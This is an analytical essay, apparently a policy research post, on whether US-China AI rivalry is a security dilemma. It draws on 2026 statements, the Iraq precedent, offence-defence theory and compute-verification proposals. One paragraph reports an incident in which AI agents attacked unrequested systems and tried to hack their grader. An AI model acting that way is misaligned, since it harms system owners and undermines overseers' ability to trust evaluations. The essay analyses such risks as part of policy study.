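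Closer surveillance could lead a rival to hide more. Spies who learn how far its AI has advanced may also learn how to catch up, so the rival has reason to treat all spying as theft. A state that expects sabotage also has reason to understate its progress, perhaps with false information. Its rival, knowing this, would no longer be reassured by modest claims. Hendrycks and colleagues propose ways to tell dangerous projects from harmless ones, but a sudden breakthrough might leave too little time to use them.

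The case for secrecy is that a rival who sees little may lack both grounds and targets for an attack. Hiding the important sites could raise B's attack threshold from 0.25 to 0.40, as denial did in the earlier example. B's leaders would also have to persuade generals and allies to risk a war over something nobody could locate. In 1964, one argument against bombing China's nuclear sites was that American intelligence might not have found them all.

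Secrecy therefore protects A only if it lowers B's chance of success enough to outweigh the fear it adds. Suppose secrecy about A's capabilities raised B's fear from 0.24 to 0.35. If A had also hidden the targets, the threshold for attack would be 0.40 and B would still wait. If B already knew where the data centres were but not what the models could do, the threshold would stay at 0.25 and B would attack. The second case seems closer to AI at present, because models are easy to hide but large data centres are not. A would do better to hide the location of its backup copies than its test results.

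### Iraq before 2003

Iraq shows how badly secrecy can hurt a state that no longer has what its enemies fear. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes under inspection. That summer, Iraq secretly destroyed most of the banned weapons it had been hiding, without inspectors present or full records, so it could not later prove that it had largely disarmed. It also kept lying about its past, denying until 1995 that it had ever had an offensive biological weapons programme.

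Iraq had some reason to fear inspectors. Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that U.S. intelligence had used the inspection mission to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. By then the inspectors had left, and American and British aircraft had bombed Iraq for four days. Coe and Vaynman use Iraq after the Gulf War as one of their cases.

Saddam was also worried about Iran. Iraq had fought Iran from 1980 to 1988, and its army was much weaker after 1991. In 2004 Saddam told George Piro, the FBI agent who questioned him in captivity, that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how America would react to his keeping inspectors out. He thought inspectors would have shown the Iranians where they could do the most damage. Uncertainty about Iraq's strength might have deterred Iran, but it also made Iraq look dangerous to America.

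Historians disagree about how deliberate this was. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer puts more weight on the regime's struggle to decide how much past cheating to admit and to get frightened officials to carry out its decisions. Saddam also had good reason in captivity to present his conduct as strategy. But American analysts would have had trouble telling a calculated bluff from a confused bureaucracy, or either from a real weapons programme.

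By late 2002, even Iraq's attempts to comply looked like concealment. In February 2003, the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council about an intercepted order to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions, which he presented as evidence that Iraq was hiding such weapons. *Saddam's Delusions* (2006), by Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, drew on captured records and interviews with Iraqi leaders. It concluded that orders like this came from an effort to make sure that nothing forbidden remained. Iraq might have given the order whether or not it had nerve agents, so the order was weak evidence that it did.

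The inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections without finding stockpiles of banned weapons. The United States and its allies still invaded in March 2003. The CIA's Iraq Survey Group later found no stockpiles either, only some old chemical shells, though it thought Saddam had hoped to resume some weapons work once sanctions ended. American leaders had other reasons to want him gone, so full openness might not have saved him.

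Hidden weapons are hard to bomb, which may have helped make a larger war against Iraq seem necessary. In 1998 the United States attacked selected sites from the air. In 2003 it took over the whole country, which didn't require knowing where any weapons were. It could do this because Iraq was weak and had no nuclear deterrent. If A had nuclear weapons, B couldn't invade to make up for not knowing what to bomb.

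## What the record of the United States and China shows

The United States and China differ from A and B in that they have quarrels over Taiwan and trade that have nothing to do with AI, neither can guarantee that its own AI is aligned, and outsiders can't be sure that either wants only security. Many observers still blame distrust for the race between them. In September 2026, analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warned that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff". But the two countries could be racing for other reasons, and even if distrust is the cause, they could distrust each other's AI or each other's government.

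### What each explanation predicts

A government with only one of these motives would probably behave as follows.

| Main motive | What officials would warn about | What the government would do |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of the rival's misaligned AI | Accidents and loss of control in the rival's laboratories | Share safety methods, even with the rival |
| Fear of the rival's aligned AI | What the rival's AI can do and what its government might order | Slow the rival down, protect its own networks, accept limits it could verify |
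| Ambition | Losing leadership and national power | Refuse even verifiable limits and press on when ahead |
| Commerce | Lost sales and markets | Let companies sell to the rival and regulate them lightly |

Some policies fit several of these motives. A government might restrict a rival's supply of chips to delay its accidents, to delay its weapons, or simply to win. Willingness to share safety methods reveals more about a government's motives. A government that feared the rival's misaligned AI would gain by making that AI safer, but one that feared an aligned AI would be more reluctant to help, because better alignment would make the AI more obedient to the rival.

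Even fear on both sides would make this a security dilemma only if both governments preferred mutual restraint to winning.

### What Chinese officials said they feared

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence and secret police agency. In September 2026 he published an article on AI risks in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen wrote that some countries and organisations could now find large numbers of software flaws and link them into complete attacks, which put China's critical infrastructure at risk. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

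Chen listed six risks. The first is that "hostile forces" will use AI to spread political rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply. This fear is about the Communist Party's hold on power, and proof that American AI was aligned would not relieve it. None of the six risks, as Martin summarises them, is that an American model might escape its makers' control.

A day after the article appeared, the Cyberspace Administration published a new version of its AI governance framework, which treats "loss of control" as a core risk. Chinese officials, then, take misalignment seriously. But the framework is guidance on AI in general, so it isn't evidence that they fear misalignment in American laboratories.

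Chen had reasons to make Mythos sound alarming. He complained in the same article about American export controls and closed models, and presented China as the open alternative. But Chinese officials seem to have had similar worries in private. About six weeks before Chen's article, Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reported that officials in Beijing feared that Mythos, which they could not obtain, might become an offensive cyber weapon. Private worries are better evidence of what people believe than a public article, although we know of these only at second hand. The fear was also reasonable. In June, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had warned that the most advanced AI could change cyber operations within months.

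Mythos belongs to a private company, but Chinese officials may not find that very reassuring. Patell and Guest quote a 2025 study by Xiao of how Chinese military researchers wrote about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The researchers linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power, even though DeepMind is based in London, and saw private firms' abilities "as an extension of state capabilities". Military researchers don't make policy, but anyone who already held this view would have found support for it in the cryptography episode of 2026, when two American companies reported their discoveries to the US government before telling the public.

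### What American officials and developers said they feared

American officials have mostly warned about falling behind. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported Treasury secretary Scott Bessent's view in June. By September, Bessent was saying that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). President Trump told reporters that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, 2026, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*). None of these remarks depends on whether Chinese AI is aligned. They are consistent with fear of a powerful rival, but also with wanting to win for its own sake.

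In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI was speeding up its own development and could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He was also alarmed by what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having companies in democracies agree on limits, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments, even though it would be hard to check that they complied.

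*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation of why he did not want American companies to slow down by more than their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He expects those projects to run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". He adds that even if the projects escaped those dangers, they could overpower democracies by force, for instance with drones. Proof that a Chinese AI was aligned would therefore remove his fear of misalignment but not his fear that the AI would be used against democracies.

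Amodei also trusts American companies more than Chinese ones to build AI safely, which is the kind of belief that creates a saviour premium. His essay gives some reason to doubt that belief, since he wrote it partly in response to an American failure and says that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

In one reply to Amodei's essay, Bauschard agrees that the United States can't stop alone but thinks Amodei hasn't explained how a lead in AI would turn into military domination. Drones need factories, minerals, energy and trained crews as well as good models. Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it has little time left to act. His charge that Amodei assumes China's AI will stay obedient seems a little unfair, because the passage he quotes also allows that it might not.

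Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on everyone's speed could suit whichever company is ahead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, instead objects to slowing down, and endorses Trump's view that the winner in AI wins everything.

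The table sorts these statements by subject.

| Speaker | Capability | Intentions | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Yixin | American models can find and exploit flaws quickly | Hostile forces may attack China or spread rumours | Not among his six risks |
| Chinese officials, in private | Mythos is powerful and out of their reach | Someone may turn it into a weapon | Not reported |
| Bessent and Trump | China may get ahead | Implied | Not given as a reason to fear China |
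| Amodei | China could build AI-driven drones | The Communist Party could dominate democracies | A risk in China, and to some extent at home |

The most common concern in these statements is the rival's capability. Only Amodei, who runs a company rather than a government, cites the risk of a rival losing control of its AI as a reason to fear that rival. When the two governments discuss loss of control with each other, they treat it as a shared danger.

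### The Washington summit, September 2026

By mid-September, worries about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the coming meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry confirmed that officials from the two countries held a first dialogue on AI that month during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

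At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents and to hold another AI dialogue by November. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), which describes these as useful steps but no major breakthrough. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China would keep up the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

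Of everything the two governments have done, the incident channel fits fear of misaligned AI best. If an American AI attacked a Chinese power grid without orders, Chinese leaders would need to learn quickly that it was an accident. But the American government might also call a deliberate attack an accident. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 70% chance that the attack was deliberate. They think the Americans would call it an accident 95% of the time if it was one, and 80% of the time if it wasn't. After the call, they would put the chance of a deliberate attack at

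(0.70 × 0.80) / (0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.95) = 0.56 / 0.845 ≈ 66%

Now suppose the Americans also send the technical details needed to stop the attack. If an honest government would do this 80% of the time and an attacker only 10% of the time, the estimate falls to

(0.70 × 0.10) / (0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.80) = 0.07 / 0.31 ≈ 23%

The channel could therefore do a lot of good if the two sides used it to help each other stop runaway systems, and much less if they used it only to exchange assurances.

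A hotline is also cheap and doesn't limit anyone's AI, so governments with any of the four motives could agree to one. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but find it hard to take "aggressive action together" because they value AI for global competition.

### The Shenzhen meeting, November 2026

On 10 November, Bessent said that the next Trump–Xi meeting would advance the new dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dialogue was partly meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange is close to what a government would do if it worried that its rival's AI was misaligned, but it is much less than letting the other side run the tests.

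Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they agreed on AI differ. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

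Neither agreement appears in the readout from Xinhua, China's state news agency, republished in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). In the readout, Xi calls for more coordination on the security risks of AI and for keeping AI under human control, which is compatible with what Bessent described but much vaguer. The "minimum guardrails" are even less certain, because the phrase comes from Trump's interview and isn't in the Reuters report. According to BigGo Finance, Trump also said on the day of the meeting that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

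A rule that humans must approve major military actions would help against a misaligned AI that might start a war by itself. It would do little to stop a government from ordering an attack and using an aligned AI to plan it. The rule would also be very hard to verify, because outsiders couldn't tell whether an officer spent an hour considering an AI's recommendation or approved it in a second.

By 6 December, neither government appeared to have announced a session of the promised November dialogue separate from the Shenzhen meeting. Officials may have treated that meeting as the dialogue, held a session without announcing it, or missed the November date.

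### Chips

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered data centres in other countries, where Chinese organisations can rent computing power. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reports.

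The two sides' statements about cyberattacks and technology controls are the part of the record that looks most like a security dilemma. Bessent defends the American lead by pointing to Chinese cyberattacks. Chen, China's intelligence chief, gives two American models as his main examples of the cyber threat to China. He also counts American technology controls, which American officials regard as protection, among the risks that AI brings to China. But alignment plays almost no part in this. Bessent's case for the controls would be just as strong if he knew that every Chinese model did exactly what the Chinese government wanted.

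The controls fit other motives too. The United States still licenses sales to China of the H200, a second-tier chip made by the American company Nvidia. This looks like a compromise between fear, which would probably rule out selling China any advanced chips, and commerce, which would favor selling the best ones. Chips are also part of a wider trade conflict. China had restricted exports of rare earths (metals that electronics manufacturers need) the year before in response to American tariffs. The two governments' trade truce ran only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

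According to Bessent, Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips. He thought it was probably many years behind in doing so. If he is right about the orders, the low numbers are a reason to doubt that China's leaders were desperate to catch up at once. A government that expected a decisive breakthrough within a year or two would presumably take every chip it could get, though it might also avoid depending on a supplier that had just shown it could cut off access.

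### The case that China would rather follow

The best alternative explanation to the security dilemma is that China's leaders are content for American AI to keep improving, as long as they can copy it. Much of the record from 2026 fits Karl Mueller's suggestion that China might let the Americans do the expensive research and then make better use of the results.

In the available accounts, Chinese officials complain mainly about being shut out of American AI. Chen criticised export controls and closed models, and the officials in Stan's report were worried about a model China could not get. In the Chinese readout from Shenzhen, Xi asks for coordination and human control, but not for the Americans to slow down. A government that saw American AI as a threat to its survival might well ask for a slowdown first.

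China may also be able to follow despite the restrictions. Martin mentions a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of its members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. As far as anyone has shown, the group was private, but Chinese companies and government agencies could presumably find ways to use American models too.

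Following makes sense if it is cheap and the gap stays small. Suppose that keeping level with the best American AI would cost China 60 and remove the danger of American domination, while staying a year behind would cost only 20. Domination would mean a loss of 1,000. Following is then better as long as the chance of being dominated because of the gap is below

(60 − 20) / 1,000 = 4%

If Chinese leaders put that chance at 2%, the expected loss would be 40 from following and 60 from keeping level. They would also have no reason to sabotage American laboratories, because that would leave them with less to copy. But if they came to think the chance was 10%, the expected loss from following would be 120, and they would do better to race.

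China's leaders could be ambitious as well as patient. China Brief (2025) describes an October 2018 Politburo study session as one of the first times the top leadership explicitly treated AI as a strategic lever for national power. That was four years before ChatGPT, and long before any American model could have threatened China's networks in the way Chen describes. But AlphaGo's victories came even earlier, so some fear of American AI may have been present from the beginning.

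China's strategy of following American companies gets riskier when those companies keep their strongest models to themselves. A model that nobody outside the company can use is harder to copy, and if it also speeds up the company's research, the gap may widen before China notices. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report warning that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort. The reported anxiety about Mythos could be an early sign that some officials no longer think following is safe, or they may have wanted access to a useful tool.

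American conduct is harder to explain as following, because the Americans believe they are ahead. It is unclear how much of it comes from fear and how much from ambition. Trump was reluctant to accept new guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. A government that feared China would ignore any limits might give this reason, but a government that mainly wanted to win would give it even if it trusted China to comply. Amodei's position is similarly ambiguous. He wants to coordinate with China on safety, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he welcomed the incident channel. But he also supported keeping export controls and wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A company that insists on its side being first would accept mutual restraint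 only on terms that preserved that side's lead, which China would have little reason to like.

In their 2026 statements and policies, the United States and China appear to be driven more by fear of what the other government might do with capable AI, mixed with considerable ambition, than by fear that the other's AI is misaligned. Alignment therefore matters less in this rivalry than it does between A and B. A serious accident could make it matter more, and the incident channel suggests that both governments have at least thought about one.

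### What public evidence cannot show

Public statements are poor evidence of motive because officials choose their words for an audience. Bessent sounded much more alarmed in September, at an event hosted by the conservative news site Breitbart, than in November, a week before a summit, when he spoke to a group that promotes good relations with China. Chen was writing for Chinese officials, who would not expect the head of state security to play down foreign threats.

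The most important judgements are probably secret. The public doesn't know how large American intelligence agencies think China's AI programme is, whether Chinese leaders believe AI could give a state a decisive strategic advantage, or what either government's military planners would do if a rival were about to gain one. Jervis's test, which requires reading both sides' archives, may not be possible for decades.

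Public evidence also can't settle whether both governments would rather hold back together than win. In the published accounts of the Washington and Shenzhen meetings, neither government offers to accept a limit on its own AI that would require a real sacrifice and that the other could verify. If one made such an offer, the other's answer would be much better evidence than anything either has said so far. A refusal would still be hard to interpret, because a frightened government might not trust the inspections.

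## What makes the dilemma milder or more severe

Many states live beside stronger neighbours without racing or fighting them, so the security dilemma must be milder in some places than in others. Jervis thought its severity depends mainly on whether attack is easier than defence and whether other states can tell the means of attack from the means of defence.

If defenders behind good fortifications can hold off twice their number, a state feels safe with half its rival's forces. When A has 100 units and B has 60, neither needs more. But if a new weapon helps attackers so much that each state feels safe only with 20% more forces than its rival, the two can't both feel safe. If A has 100 units, B wants 120, A then wants 144, and so on.

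Being able to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones can stop an arms race. A state can't invade with fortifications, so its rival has no reason to match them. Jervis's modern example was the missile submarine. In the 1970s its missiles probably weren't accurate enough to destroy many military targets, and they were little use against other submarines, so each superpower could build more without weakening the other's ability to retaliate. Missiles in silos were more alarming because they suited a first strike as well as retaliation.

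The two conditions together give Jervis's four cases.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Others can't tell attack from defence** | 1. States that want only safety behave like aggressors | 2. The dilemma remains, but both sides can be safe at once |
| **Others can tell them apart** | 3. No dilemma, but aggression may pay | 4. Safest, and an aggressor's weapons give it away |

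Jervis thought most of history resembled the second case. Europe before 1914 came closer to the first, but largely because its leaders wrongly believed that attack had the advantage. He argued that they would have been in the fourth case if they had understood their own weapons. Governments could likewise wrongly believe that AI gives attack the advantage.

### Cyber, conventional and nuclear forces

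Cyber defenders have to protect everything, because an attacker needs only one flaw. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects AI to help attackers more in the near term, because it can speed up most of what they do, while defenders still have to check alarms, coordinate between teams and install fixes without breaking anything. A review of the research, *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), also found that AI had helped attackers more than defenders. According to both, the balance could eventually favour defenders.

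Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and attackers have a 30% chance of finding each one that the defenders miss. If the defenders fix 95, the attackers have an 83% chance of finding at least one of the other five. If the defenders fix 99, that chance falls to 30%. AI that checks every line of code could find those last few flaws, provided the defenders get to use it before the attackers do.

Repairing your own software threatens nobody, but an AI that can find flaws to repair can also find flaws to exploit. Cyberspace therefore looks like the first case for now, and it may move towards the second.

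It is harder to say whether AI's use in conventional war makes the dilemma milder or more severe. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommends using AI in ways that exploit large numbers, deception, resilient networks and junior commanders' freedom to decide how to carry out orders. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, the report bases its argument for numbers on a model from the time of the First World War. In the model's simplest form, a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. A hundred drones that are each four times as effective as a cheap one have a strength of 40,000, while 250 cheap ones have 62,500 and would win with about 150 left.

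Large numbers can help either side, but deception often helps the defender. RAND also sees offensive operations becoming harder, based on the experience of Ukraine, though it warns that such balances can change quickly. Weapons are also getting harder to tell apart. RAND expects cruise missiles and attack drones to become less distinct, and Vaynman and Volpe describe how a cargo ship with AI navigation could become a crewless warship that looks like any other freighter. If defense has the advantage but weapons are hard to tell apart, this is probably the second case.

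Nuclear forces are close to the fourth case for a state whose submarines can hide. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI could erode confidence in retaliation if it could reliably find those submarines. Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike still apply, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* reaches much the same view even for an attacker with a large technological lead.

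Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks cost has been the real obstacle to countering B's nuclear forces. If a missile costs B $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs A $10 million, A can't afford to match B's missiles. But by the mid-2030s, AI that does most of the design and management could cut A's costs by a factor of ten. A could then afford thousands of interceptors, along with satellites to track submarines and mobile launchers.

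The arithmetic is less favourable to A than Pimpale suggests. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Pimpale's example of a $100,000 interceptor requires a hundredfold cut. Even a tenfold cut would be difficult, because production makes up 31% to 51% of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale cites. If AI made all research and administration free, costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. Pimpale replies in part that many components are expensive mainly because of their design and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

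The argument also holds only if A's AI is well ahead of B's. If B had equally good AI, its missiles would get cheaper too, and A would still have to spend ten dollars for every dollar B spends.

### The dead zone and the AI cartel

The same AI model might repair A's networks, plan its drone attacks and search radar images for B's submarines. A defensive advantage in one of these domains therefore does little to reassure B.

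Jervis asked whether other states can tell attack from defence. Vaynman and Volpe ask whether they can tell military technology from civilian, and how widely each state uses the technology. They compared 24 weapon technologies. Warships are widely used but easy to recognise, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could do without inspections. Nuclear technology is less widely used but harder to identify as military. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about the country's other forces.

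In the dead zone, a technology is both hard to recognise and used almost everywhere. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said the Shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check this. Inspections might have helped, but they would have exposed sensitive satellites. The talks failed, and Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control AI itself to fail for the same reasons.

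One proposal is to make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, the missiles were in buried silos while the space rockets still stood above ground, because the armed forces wanted protection and the space agencies wanted to lift heavy loads. Governments could choose to separate military and civilian AI in a similar way. A cartel of leading states and companies would require military systems to carry a digital watermark, run on special chips or stay on separate networks, and would sell military AI only to countries that accepted these rules. Companies might join to keep government customers, much as American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention when exclusion threatened to cost them $600 million a year.

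B can tell from a watermark that a system is military, but it can't assume that an unmarked system is civilian, because A could run its most dangerous AI without a watermark. Even if B knew that a system was military, it still wouldn't know whether A meant to attack with it.

Vaynman and Volpe say the cartel could work only if no member could keep a secret advantage for long and if being first to build very powerful AI didn't bring a massive advantage. If B already fears that A could win a decisive advantage, B doesn't believe these conditions hold.

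### How large the lead is and how fast it grows

Jervis's two conditions describe weapons, but how much an AI lead frightens a rival also depends on the lead's size and how long it will last. A six-month lead is fairly harmless if A needs three years to turn better AI into better forces, because B will have caught up by then.

Fast progress makes the same lead more dangerous. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones, and a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities are doubling every four months, compared with eight months previously. At the old rate, a seven-month lead would make the leader about 1.8 times as capable. At the new rate, it makes the leader about 3.4 times as capable, even though the follower is no further behind in time. (Twice the score on a test doesn't necessarily mean twice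 the damage in a war.)

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr argues that superintelligence will arrive gradually, sooner in some fields than in others, and that new discoveries will still need years of testing and manufacture. If so, no single moment would let one state dominate the rest. His argument is plausible for submarines and factories, but less convincing for cyberattacks, which need no factory, or for AI research itself, where one improvement can speed up the next. Mazarr admits that a sharp threshold would change this conclusion.

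### When both sides think alignment is hard

Beliefs about alignment can make the dilemma milder or worse, depending on whose AI they concern. In the earlier assurance game, a state got 10 from mutual restraint, 8 from racing alone, 4 if both raced and 0 from holding back alone. We can add the risk that whoever wins a race releases a misaligned AI, which lowers both states' payoffs by 4 on average. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

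If A trusts its own AI but not B's, it still expects 8 from racing alone. If both race, it expects 4 − 2 = 2, because B's AI might come first. If A holds back alone, it expects −4. With *p* as the chance that B holds back, A should hold back when

10*p* − 4(1 − *p*) > 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* > 3/4

The table gives the result for each belief, and for a disaster five times as costly.

| What both states believe | Trust needed if a misaligned AI costs 4 | Trust needed if it costs 20 |
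|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy for everyone | 67% | 67% |
| Alignment is hard for everyone | 40% | 15% |
| Our AI is safe, theirs may not be | 75% | 88% |

The worse a misalignment disaster would be, the easier restraint becomes when both states fear their own AI. When each fears only the other's AI, as A and B do, the saviour premium makes restraint harder, so warnings about how bad the disaster would be could make them race faster.

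Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, bases a proposal on the second belief. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the two countries need to agree only on which catastrophes to avoid. They would settle in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing much more AI research on its own or trying harder to manipulate its tests, and slow down specified kinds of work when the signs appeared. The American–Chinese incident channel is based on the same shared fear. But Wagman also says that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is under the same limits. Even in the second row, a state should race if it thinks there is only a 10% chance that its rival will hold back.

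A government that trusts its own engineers may also think the warning signs apply only to its rival. An accident at home might change its mind, unless it kept the accident secret.

### Promising not to attack

A and B could try to make the dilemma milder without settling whether either AI is aligned. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes, which would reduce each side's fear of a surprise attack. The main weakness is that a promise is easy to break, and Mazarr agrees that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. He therefore also recommends good intelligence gathering, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and resilience, and calls the combination "Resilient Equilibrium".

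Some of these measures work against each other. Mazarr recommends that the United States learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding and dispersing parts of its own. If both countries followed this advice, each would hide the information the other most needed.

A could also signal good intentions by giving up research on finding submarines, since it doesn't need that research to retaliate. But Jervis noted that a state may need such research to learn whether its own submarines are safe. AI would weaken the signal further, because A could give up the research but keep a model able to do it later.

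### Keeping capabilities roughly balanced

If neither state is far ahead, neither can easily dominate the other, whatever the goals of its AI or government. Such a balance would also preserve the cost advantage that protects B's missiles. The states needn't be equal, since a weaker nuclear power can still resist a stronger one, as Fearon argued. An 80,000 Hours interview gives the example of Russia and the United States.

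Leopold Aschenbrenner argues against balance in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He thinks a tight race is the most dangerous kind, because both sides will abandon caution for fear of losing, and that only a healthy lead gives the democracies room for mistakes. This objection is serious if alignment is hard and the leader would use its lead to slow down, but much weaker if both systems are already aligned.

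Balance also has weaknesses that don't depend on alignment. If attack is easy enough, equal states still feel unsafe, like the two that each wanted 20% more than the other. Fast progress can also upset a balance before anyone notices. And to reach a balance, the leader would have to slow down or share its technology, which it has little reason to do. Pimpale makes the same point about a treaty to limit interceptors and satellites, which would benefit only the state that is behind.

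### Checking computing power instead of alignment

Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can judge an AI's goals. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let a joint body monitor it. Neither country would have to stop training, but each would have warning of what the other was building and could see its progress more easily, so surprise would be less likely.

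Computing leaves no physical trace like the enriched uranium that nuclear inspectors measure. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) therefore proposes putting a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor would block forbidden work, such as training beyond an agreed size, without reporting what the chip was doing. If someone tampered with the processor, the chip would disable itself. The states could update the rules together as the technology changed. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse think this is feasible, but the states would still have to find chips without the processor.

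The approach's main weakness is that computing power is only a rough guide to what an AI can do, and becomes less reliable over time. If better methods halved the computing needed every eight months, then after two years a training run one-eighth the size of the limit could produce an AI as capable as those the limit was meant to catch. Models can also gain abilities by thinking for longer, without another training run. A and B already have powerful systems, so the checks would mostly show how quickly successors were coming.

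Better monitoring might make agreement harder. Daley points out that software that detects a forbidden run can also infer a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking records. The inspected state then offers less data, which leaves more doubt, so its rival asks for more access. Politicians also have to decide how much doubt is acceptable. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from the science of detecting explosions. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

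A leading state that expected to stay ahead would have little reason to join such an agreement, since warning its rival would weaken its lead. Daley thinks an agreement of this kind is most plausible when neither side can be sure a lead will last.

### Making a rival's AI less dangerous

B can make itself more resilient without A's consent. The Rideout strategy of Frelinger and Mueller draws on the Cold War, when the superpowers became safer partly by making sure their forces could survive an attack. Under this strategy, the United States would protect its AI industry and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster however the race went. If B did the same, the balance would shift from attack towards defence, and B would have less to fear from A's AI, whether that AI was misaligned or following orders. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon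 Requires Endurance*, treats resilience as a core part of competing in AI, which might make it more appealing to a government that wants to win.

The main weakness of resilience is that it takes time to build. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises about an AI catastrophe in which participants stressed that resilience has to exist before the crisis. Backup systems and spare capacity also cost money every year, and Mueller notes that companies may resist paying for protection they aren't convinced they need. If AI attacks improve faster than power companies can replace old equipment, B could spend heavily and still fall behind.

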